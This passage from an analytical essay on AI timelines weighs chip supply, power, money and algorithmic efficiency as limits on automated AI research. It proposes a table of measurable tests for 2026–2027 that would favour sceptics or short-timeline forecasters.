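If AI's supply of computing power grew more slowly, better algorithms might make up for it, but so far they have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With computing power at 10 and efficiency at 100, doubling efficiency doesn't change capability, while doubling computing power quadruples it. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have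 developed algorithms that suit big computers only because they kept getting bigger computers, and might find others if they had to.

Experiments need chips as well. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. A hundred thousand automated researchers could therefore spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

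Shortages of electricity and building sites could limit spending before money runs out. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 12 per cent of what the four firms planned to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations are a growing problem but so far not a barrier.

### Tests for the next two years

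The limits in the table below are judgement calls, but writing them down beforehand makes it harder for either side to explain away a result.

| Test | Reading in 2026 | Would favour the sceptics | Would favour short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stock grows about 3.3-fold a year | Growth falls below 2-fold and AI progress slows with it | Growth falls below 2-fold and AI progress keeps its pace |
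| Power and sites | At least 20 American projects cancelled in three months | Companies have chips they cannot plug in | Companies build elsewhere with little delay |
| Money | $725 billion planned, up 77% | Firms cut spending because revenue disappoints | Revenue grows fast enough to pay for most of the spending |
| Real work | 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks about 16 minutes | Under 30 minutes at the end of 2027 | About two hours at the end of 2027 |
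| Research speed-up | About 9% per index point, probably less | Stays under 10% in controlled trials | Passes 15% in controlled trials |

The chip test would be the most informative. Computing power and algorithms have improved together for years, so it is very hard to tell how much each has contributed. If the supply of chips slows and AI progress does not, the feedback loop must account for much of that progress. If the supply never slows, the test provides little evidence either way, and a forecaster has to rely on the other tests.

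The two-hour figure for real work assumes that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon starts doubling every five months, as its 50 per cent horizon has done. Falling short of that figure would support Narayanan and Kapoor even if scores on METR's tests kept rising, because companies need work that is reliably right. It would not rule out faster AI research, though, since a laboratory can run an agent many times and keep the best answer when answers are easy to check.

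Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Good results inside laboratories may therefore not carry over to the rest of the economy, and forecasters who are right about research could still be wrong about offices and hospitals.

The speed of progress alone is a poor guide to the last test. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which a self-amplifying loop can start before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be fast without one. It recommends measuring the feedback directly, along with how well improvements carry over into the next system, how long each development cycle takes and how quickly further progress gets harder.

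Most of those numbers are internal to the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents. Ideally, they would also like trials that randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams get, though they admit these would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both.
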